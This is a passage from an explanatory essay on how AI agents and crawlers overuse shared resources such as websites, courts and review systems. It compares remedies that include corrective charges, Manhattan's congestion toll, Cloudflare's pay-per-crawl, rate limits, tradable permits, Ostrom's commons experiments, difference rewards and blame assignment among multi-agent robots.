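The letters, bug reports and papers used to be hard to write, and the effort kept their numbers down, although hardly anyone had designed it as a limit. AI removed most of the effort for the sender but not for the receiver. Crawlers differ a little, since downloading a page was easy long before chatbots, and AI has mainly given more companies a reason to download everything. Electricity use involves no overworked reader and has little in common with the other cases except that many small uses add up to a large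 total.

AI may also reduce the receiver's work. Governments brought in AI tools in a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, and STOC lets reviewers use language models to check proofs. If reading became as easy as writing, much of the problem could disappear. But many laws restrict automated decisions by governments, and STOC still expects people to judge the papers.

Each of the ten herders bears a tenth of the damage his own cow does. A company that crawls Wikipedia bears hardly any of the burden it puts on the site, however few crawlers there are, so it is more like the owner of Pigou's smoky factory than a herder. Researchers who submit papers are more like the herders. They wait longer for decisions when everyone submits more, and many of them also have to review the submissions.

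Wikipedia's articles also remain after a crawler reads them, unlike grass after grazing. Crawlers strain the capacity to deliver the articles, but that capacity comes back as soon as the traffic stops. Volunteers recover more slowly, and one who gives up checking bug reports may never return. Mueller and colleagues add that companies mostly reuse Wikimedia's work without crediting it, although credit is an important way to attract new contributors. If fewer people write articles as a result, Wikipedia could shrink over many years, somewhat like a fish stock with too few young fish.

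Another difference is that somebody controls access to each of these resources, as nobody did in Hardin's pasture. Wikimedia can block a crawler and STOC can refuse a paper. Courts have less freedom, since they usually have to deal with any claim that meets the rules. Restricting access has drawbacks too. *Mining the commons*, an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, says that Wikimedia's paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others look uncomfortably close to the enclosure of common land, though it accepts that they could also be seen as a sensible way to recover costs. The second description seems fairer as long as anyone can still read and copy Wikimedia's articles for free, because the companies are then paying for fast bulk delivery and nobody has lost access.

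Finally, a handful of companies may send a large part of a website's automated traffic, whereas the herders in the pasture all keep similar numbers of cattle. Each request is tiny, but a company whose agents make millions of them may account for a substantial share of the load, which it could remove overnight with a single change to its software. A court has no comparable party to contact when ten thousand claimants each send one letter with a plausible grievance.

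## How can agents be made to count the costs they put on others?

A website that blocks a crawler stops the harm, but it also stops any use that was worth more than the harm. Charging for the harm can stop only the uses that are worth less. In the town of a hundred drivers, each trip does 100 units of damage, of which the driver bears 1. A *corrective charge* of 99 makes her pay for the rest. Someone who gains 9 by driving instead of walking would end up 91 worse off if she drove, so she walks. A patient who gains 150 by reaching the hospital still drives and ends up 50 better off. The town doesn't have to find out who is ill, because only the patients think the trip is worth the charge.

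This works well because the example measures everything in the same units. In a real town people pay in money, so a rich commuter may pay for a slightly more comfortable journey while a poor patient stays at home.

Sharing out the money can reduce this. The ten patients pay 990 in total. If the town divides that equally among all hundred people, each gets 9.9, which almost makes up for the 10 units of fumes each walker breathes. Compared with a day on which nobody drives, each walker loses 0.1 and each patient gains 50.9.

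### Finding the right price

To make agents count the harm they cause, somebody has to estimate it. *Social Impact* points out that much of the damage from pollution happens far in the future or in other places. The price put on that damage therefore depends on how much weight people give to later generations and to strangers who lose their land. AI may improve predictions of the damage, but it can't settle how much weight those people should get.

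A rough estimate of the cost to others is sometimes good enough. An ordinary driver gains only 8 by driving and a patient gains 149, so any charge between those two numbers deters the ordinary driver but not the patient. Precision matters more when people's benefits are spread out. If the town charged 40, someone who gained 60 from her trip would drive, and the group would lose 40 overall.

A charge based on the harm measured on a crowded resource can be too high, even if the measurement is accurate. At a load of 99 jobs a second, one more job on the shared computer adds 99 seconds to other people's delays. But each result is worth only one second of waiting to the person who wants it, so a charge equal to 99 seconds would leave the computer idle. The right charge is 0.9 seconds, which is the harm a job does at the best load of 90 jobs a second. To find it, the owner must either know how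 delays change with load or start with a low charge and raise it gradually.

The same example helps explain why people resist charges. With a charge equivalent to 0.9 seconds of waiting, each user waits only 0.1 seconds, but the wait and the charge together equal what the result is worth to her. Before the charge she waited a full second, so she is no better off. The whole gain, 81 seconds for every second the computer runs, goes to the owner, who collects the charge. Users benefit only if the owner returns the money or spends it on something they want.

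People may also object to a charge that would clearly help them. If everyone in the town gains only 9 from driving, the charge raises each person's net result from −90 to 1, and nobody pays it. But *Social Impact* notes that these people still want to drive and only the tax stops them. A voter who thinks about her own trip and assumes everyone else's traffic will stay the same sees a lost convenience and no benefit.

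### Nine dollars to enter Manhattan

In the 1950s, the economist William Vickrey proposed charging drivers to enter Manhattan. Plans failed in 1977, 1987 and 2008, and the toll began in January 2025. The transport authority's board had approved $15, but the state paused the scheme and then cut the toll to $9, so politics influenced the price. Drivers pay it once a day to use the streets south of 60th Street, with a large discount at night.

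*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) estimates the toll's effect by comparing Google Maps data for the zone with a weighted mix of other large American cities. Average speeds in the zone rose by 11% because of the toll. The gain fell from 15% in the first four months to 10% after that, probably because some drivers came back when they noticed that the roads were faster.

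According to the MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from the authority that runs the toll, 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year. The toll was on course to raise over $550 million for public transport after costs.

Roads outside the zone also became faster, because drivers going to Manhattan use them too. Speeds rose by 6.4% on the roads where at least four in five drivers were going to or from the zone. Trips that stayed outside the zone became only 0.4% to 1.9% faster, but there are so many of them that most of the total benefit to drivers came from trips on which nobody paid.

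The toll did little to improve air quality, which suggests that a charge aimed at delays may not do much about pollution. The MTA cites a Cornell University study that found a 22% drop in fine particles in the zone, but Cook and colleagues found no detectable change. Warren (2026), in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*, reports that the city's health department reached a similar conclusion. The later findings seem more believable, since traffic fell by only 11% and is only one source of these particles.

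Cook and colleagues write that existing tolls are far from the theoretical ideal. The harm a car does depends on which street it uses and when, but New York charges the same $9 at ten in the morning as at five in the afternoon. This crude toll still helped, partly because removing a few cars from a crowded road speeds up all the others.

Support for a charge often grows once people have seen it in operation. In Stockholm, two-thirds of residents opposed even a six-month trial, which began in 2006, but about 70% supported the charge by 2011 (National Observer, 2024). In New York, support rose much less, from 38% in the months before the toll began to 41% in the months after, according to surveys in Yang's *Essays in the Economics of Transportation* (2025).

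The people who pay the toll most often may support it more than the general public does. In a poll published by the Partnership for New York City, a business group, 66% of adults who drove into the zone at least a few times a week supported the toll, compared with 27% of voters across the state. Regular drivers may be more supportive because they gain the most from faster roads, or because they are richer.

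### Charging crawlers

Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (July 2025) announced a way for websites to charge AI crawlers. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. A site owner sets one price per request for the whole site. A crawler that asks for a page without offering to pay gets back a message with the price and can then pay or leave.

Such a charge could make a company consider its total use even if each page costs almost nothing. If its crawler ran up $5,000 in bandwidth costs, as one did at Read the Docs, the company would have to pay them. But the charge will change the crawler's behaviour only if someone who can change that behaviour sees the bill. If an AI agent's user pays a fixed monthly fee, the charge will not make the agent more careful unless the company that runs the agent changes how it behaves.

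A single price per request also fits the harm badly, since Wikipedia's obscure articles cost much more to serve than its popular ones.

A year later, in *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy called crawling "a crude measure of value" and announced that Cloudflare was experimenting with payment per use, in which an AI search company would pay when a publisher's work appeared in its results. The post gives no figures for the money the original scheme raised or the crawling it prevented.

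Payment per use may be fairer to writers, but it no longer charges companies for the burden they put on the website. A company that downloaded a page a thousand times and never used it would owe nothing. The same post contains a better idea for reducing that burden, which is to tell bots when a page hasn't changed since their last visit so that they can skip it. Cloudflare's data suggest that over half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to such pages. Like Adam the herder, the operators of these bots may need information more than a charge.

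### Limits and permits

A limit avoids the need to put a price on harm, but a limit on each user does not cap the total. Ten users can each safely take 1 unit a round from the fishery. If an eleventh joined and also took 1 unit a round, the fish would run out even though everyone had obeyed the limit.

Websites have this problem with *rate limits*, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given time. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and has 1,000 accounts. A limit of one request every ten seconds keeps the server safe even if every account is busy, but when only 50 are busy, they can use only a twentieth of its capacity. A limit of two requests a second would let those 50 use all of it, but if all 1,000 accounts were busy, they could send 2,000 requests a second.

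The server could instead divide its 100 requests a second equally among all active accounts. Each of the 50 users would then get two. But if one of them opened 50 extra accounts, he would get 51 requests a second and everyone else would get one.

A limit on the total protects the resource however many users there are, but it doesn't settle who gets to use it. If it's first come, first served, everyone hurries. In Alaska's halibut fishery, boats raced for a shared quota, and by the early 1990s they were catching it in a few days a year. In 1995 the government gave each owner a share of the quota instead, and the season grew to about eight months.

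With *tradable permits*, users can also buy and sell their shares. Suppose the town allows ten trips a day and gives out ten permits by lottery. On average, one goes to a patient and nine go to people who would just prefer not to walk. Those nine would sell for anything over 8, and the patients without permits would pay up to 149, so both sides gain from trading. All ten patients end up driving, even though the town doesn't know who they are.

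The town does need to know how many permits to issue. If it issued 20, ten people would drive for convenience, and each would leave the group 91 worse off. If it issued five, five patients would stay at home, and the group would lose 50 for each of them. To set a charge, the town has to know how much harm one car does but can let drivers determine the number of cars, whereas with permits it sets the number and drivers determine the price. Permits are therefore safer where a small excess can destroy the resource, as in the fishery, while a charge works better on a day when twenty people fall ill.

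Giving every account free permits would again reward people for opening more accounts. Selling the permits or setting an ordinary charge per request avoids this, because someone who spreads a thousand requests over ten accounts still pays for a thousand.

Any limit also needs enforcement. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), describes an experiment in which Colombian villagers who depended on local forests played a game about harvesting from a forest. In five villages, the players could talk to one another. In five others, they could not talk, but a rule limited each person to the amount that was best for the group, with a one in 16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding the limit. The villagers under the rule took more than the ones who could talk.

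With those odds, a fine has to exceed 16 times the gain from cheating before it deters someone who cares only about money. The experimenters chose the low chance because inspections in poor rural areas are rare. The result suggests that a rarely enforced rule can work less well than letting people talk to each other. It doesn't show that rate limits fail, because a server can check every request.

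### Buying out the neighbour

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the people involved could often settle such conflicts by bargaining. Clara's cow is worth £85 a year to her and costs her nine neighbours £135 in total. If she had a right to keep it, they could pay her £100 to sell it. Each neighbour would pay about £11 and save £15, and Clara would be £15 better off. If she needed their permission instead, she would have to offer them at least £135, which is more than the cow is worth to her. The cow goes in either case, and the law affects only whether the neighbours have to pay Clara.

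Coase thought this would work only if bargaining cost little, and bargaining becomes harder as the number of people grows. If one neighbour refuses to contribute, the other eight can pay £12.50 each and still gain, so each neighbour would like to be the one who refuses. If three refuse, the remaining six would have to pay almost £17 each to save £15, and the deal collapses. Paying Clara also gives the other herders a reason to buy cows in order to be paid to sell them.

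An AI agent might negotiate with a thousand others in a few seconds, which no herder could do. But it would still do best for its user by letting the others pay, so faster negotiation alone would not secure the deal.

Bargaining works better between a few large parties. IT Brief reports that Cloudflare counted more than 50 major licensing agreements between publishers and AI companies in a year. Most websites are too small to get AI companies to negotiate with them.

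Coase also stressed that a harm requires two parties, and that the victim can sometimes prevent it more cheaply than the other party can. Wikimedia, for example, might reduce some of the crawling by offering its pictures for bulk download.

### What happens when people can talk

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether people could solve the problem without an outside authority. In each round, eight players divided their tokens between a private investment that paid a fixed five cents per token and a shared pool whose return fell as the group invested more. The group earned most if it put 36 tokens into the pool, but selfish players would put in eight each, or 64 in total.

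The pool followed the same kind of curve as Gordon's fishery, so the earlier formula for owners who share a fishing ground applies. It predicts that eight players will keep 4 × 8/9², or about 40%, of the best possible surplus. Ostrom reports the results of these and similar experiments in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998). The last figure after costs comes from her Nobel lecture.

| Tokens each | What the players could do | Share of the best possible gain | After fees and fines |
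|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing but invest | 37% | – |
| 10 | Talk before every round | Nearly 100% | – |
| 25 | Nothing but invest | −3% | – |
| 25 | Talk before every round | 62% | – |
| 25 | Fine one another | 39% | Gain wiped out |
| 25 | Talk once, then fine one another | 85% | 69% |
| 25 | Agree on their own fines | 93% | 90% |

In experiments, players who could talk to each other mostly kept their agreements about how much to invest, although standard game theory predicts that talking makes no difference when nobody can enforce promises. With ten tokens each to invest, players broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 opportunities (5%). With 25 tokens, they had more to gain by cheating and did so 13% of the time. After each round they learned only the group's total, so they could not tell who had cheated. They scolded the unknown culprit anyway, with remarks such as "some scumbucket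 is investing more than we agreed upon", and this was often enough to curb the cheating.

Fines alone worked poorly. A player could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents, and players did this so often that they lost whatever they had gained. Some who were fined took revenge on the players they suspected of fining them.

The groups that agreed on their own fines had the best result, but this may be partly because they contained people who found it easy to agree. Six groups of experienced players had the chance to set their own fines, and only four did. The other two earned 56% of the possible gain and broke the agreements they did make 42% of the time.

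Field studies point in a similar direction. In Nepal, irrigation systems run by farmers were in better repair than government systems, got more water to the farmers at the far end and produced more food, even after researchers allowed for differences in the surroundings. The finding held in a later set of 229 systems. In a study of 163 forests, the trees were no denser in officially protected areas than elsewhere. Denser forest was associated with monitoring by the people who used it, though people may also guard a forest more carefully if it is worth guarding.

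Ostrom first looked for specific rules that worked everywhere, but gave up. Researchers had found 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do. She instead listed broader design principles that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. More than a hundred later studies examined these principles, and two-thirds supported them. She warned against too much optimism, since many groups have tried to manage shared resources and failed.

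### Could anonymous software agents do the same?

Software agents can overuse a shared pool without human greed. In 1997 Peter Deadman programmed simple agents with rules of thumb like those the human players had described, such as investing more whenever the pool had just paid over five cents. Ostrom reports that the agents overused the pool much as the players had.

One of her principles is that someone has to monitor how much each user takes. This is easier with agents than with people, because a server can record every request, while a villager has to walk around the forest to check.

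Another principle is a clear boundary between legitimate users and everyone else. Anonymous agents make this boundary hard to maintain, because one agent can be copied a thousand times within hours, and outsiders can't tell whether the copies belong to a thousand people or to one. The same problem undermines *graduated sanctions*, which start very small and grow if someone keeps breaking the rules, because an agent that can return under a new name is treated as a first offender each time.

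In Ostrom's account, resource users also help write their own rules, which have to suit local conditions. AI agents did this in the GovSim fishery simulation, with mixed results. On the open internet, an agent's promise is unreliable if its user can change its instructions the next day.

The principles suit the companies that run the agents better than the agents themselves. There are fewer companies, they can be identified, and they expect to deal with the same websites next year. Cloudflare already asks that bots identify themselves and state their purpose. A website could then talk to the operator, warn it after the first offence and block all its agents after the fifth. The principles are easier still to apply within a single organisation, because the organisation knows who is responsible for each agent.

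Two of the principles would still be difficult to meet: that users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes, and that governments recognise their right to make rules. Rival companies that met to agree on how much each would use might also have to justify the meeting to a competition authority.

### Building the cost into the agent

The builder of an AI agent can also change the agent's goal. A *difference reward* scores an agent by the group's result with the agent's act minus the group's result without it. When all hundred people drive, the total is −9,000. If one walks instead, the 99 drivers gain 10 each, the walker gains 1, and the cars do 9,900 of damage, so the total is 990 + 1 − 9,900 = −8,909. The difference reward for driving is therefore −9,000 − (−8,909) = −91.

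The difference reward is *G*(*a*, *o*) − *G*(*w*, *o*), where *G* is the group's total, *a* is the agent's act, *w* is the act of walking and *o* is what everyone else does. The agent cannot change the second term, so it can raise its score only by raising the group's total by the same amount.

The corrective charge gives the same number as the difference reward. A driver gains 8 by driving, so after paying the charge of 99 she is 91 worse off. Both methods leave the agent with *b* − *C*. The charge changes the price of driving and leaves the agent as selfish as before, while the difference reward changes the agent's goal. Under either method, an agent acting for a hospital patient would still drive, because the benefit of 150 exceeds the cost of 100.

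Rewarding every agent with the group's total would be simpler and would also give them the right goal, but an agent would find it hard to learn from that reward. Suppose each of the other 99 people tosses a coin to decide whether to drive. The number of cars then varies by about five either way, which moves the total by about 450, so the agent's own effect of 91 is hard to detect. Its difference reward for driving, by contrast, is −91 every time.

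Difference rewards can fail when harm depends on a threshold. If twice as many walkers cross a lawn as it takes to kill the grass, no walker's score includes a penalty for the dead grass, because it would have died without any one of them. Even walkers who cared only about the group's total could keep crossing. A charge equal to the harm of one more crossing would also fail, because that harm is zero.

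People also have to want an agent that counts the costs it puts on others. A user who can choose between an assistant that drives her and one that makes her walk for other people's benefit may well choose the first.

### Dividing blame among robots

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies robots that do little or no harm alone but cause harm together. One warehouse robot can carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor without bothering anybody, but several at once block the corridor for human workers.

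Each robot first plans its own task and ignores the others. A central monitor then works out the total penalty for the side effects of all the plans and divides it among the robots. Finally, each robot makes a new plan that accounts for its share.

To divide the penalty, the monitor calculates how much each robot could have reduced it by changing something under its control, such as the size of its shelf. If *R* is the total penalty, *M* the largest possible penalty and *r* the reduction a particular robot could have made, that robot's blame is *R* × (*M* + *r*) divided by the sum of (*M* + *r*) for all the robots. This formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

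Suppose *R* is 8 and *M* is 10. One robot could have cut the penalty by 6, and another could not have reduced it at all. The first gets 8 × 16/26, or about 4.9, and the second gets 8 × 10/26, or about 3.1. These shares add up to the whole penalty, which difference rewards often don't. But the second robot gets a substantial share of the blame for a penalty it could not reduce. Since *r* can never be larger than *M*, no robot gets more than twice the blame of any other.

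Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in simulations of underwater robots carrying chemical samples past coral, kitchen robots carrying food near smelly bins, and warehouse robots moving shelves. The method reduced the penalty more than the alternatives, including difference rewards, even when only half the robots changed their plans. With a hundred robots, the best-performing version took about six minutes to run in the underwater setting and nearly five hours in the kitchen.

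The researchers also ran a small test of the new method with two real wheeled robots on one map. Side effects occurred in 40% of the situations the robots encountered with neither method, 39% with difference rewards and 10% with the new method. The version that reached 10% also included a learning step that predicted penalties in situations the first plans had not covered. The researchers don't describe a similar step for the difference rewards, so the blame formula may account for only part of the improvement.

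The robots put their own tasks first and reduce side effects only when doing so doesn't interfere with those tasks. This approach works for a robot that has two equally good routes and doesn't know that one of them causes trouble. It wouldn't help with the hundred drivers, because each would put her own gain of 8 first and keep driving.

The monitor must also know the penalty for every combination of actions, which people must either build in or teach it. A warehouse owner might manage that, but nobody could write a complete list of everything AI agents might together do to a court or Wikimedia, with a penalty for each.

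Later research on language-model agents has mostly studied the related problem of how to assign credit or blame for a team's performance on its own task. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses the *Shapley value*, which averages an agent's contribution over every possible order in which the agents could join the team. The same method assigned 100 units of damage to each of the hundred users in the earlier example. A hundred agents can form about 10³⁰ different groups, so in practice researchers have to estimate the Shapley value.

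*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a method closer to the difference reward. Rerunning a long conversation without each agent in turn takes too much computation, so the method often builds its comparison from text the agents have already produced.

*Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) avoids penalizing the same damage several times by splitting one penalty equally among the events linked to that damage. It holds back part of the penalty when the cause is uncertain. If it held back a fifth and linked four events to the damage, each event would bear a fifth of the full penalty.

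It is still hard to tell which agent is at fault. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) cites a test in which automatic tools, given a full record of what a team of agents did, identified the decisive mistake in only about a third of failed runs. Overuse is easier to trace than a mistake in reasoning, since a log can record how many requests each agent sent.

### What each remedy has to know

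The remedies differ a lot in the information they need.

| Remedy | How much harm an act does | Who acted | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective charge | Yes, at the best level of use | Only who should pay | Not directly |
| Limit on each agent | Only a safe total | Yes, and how many agents there are | No |
| Tradable permits | Only a safe total | Only whether they hold a permit | Yes |
| Bargaining | Each party must know its own loss | Yes | No |
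| Talking and promising | Roughly | No | Yes |
| Fines within a group | Roughly | Yes | Helpful |
| Difference reward | Yes, with and without the act | Yes | Yes, if harm depends on it |
| Blame assignment | Yes, for every combination of acts | Yes, and what else each could have done | Yes |

Talking requires surprisingly little information, but the players in the laboratory were eight people who had met face to face in one room.

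The operator of a website visited by thousands of anonymous agents usually knows the total load and little else. Some sites therefore make every visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before sending a page. A person's browser solves it in a moment, but someone who wants a million pages needs a lot of computing time. The puzzle works like a fee for each page, except that the site doesn't have to identify or bill anyone, and visitors can't avoid it by opening extra accounts.

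Nobody receives what a user spends on a puzzle, though. If the users of the crowded computer had to spend the equivalent of 0.9 seconds on a puzzle for each job, the load would fall from 99 jobs to 90, but they would be exactly as badly off as before. The 81 seconds of benefit that a money charge would have collected would be used up as electricity. Puzzles make more sense when the sender and the victim are different, as when a crawler slows a site for its human readers.
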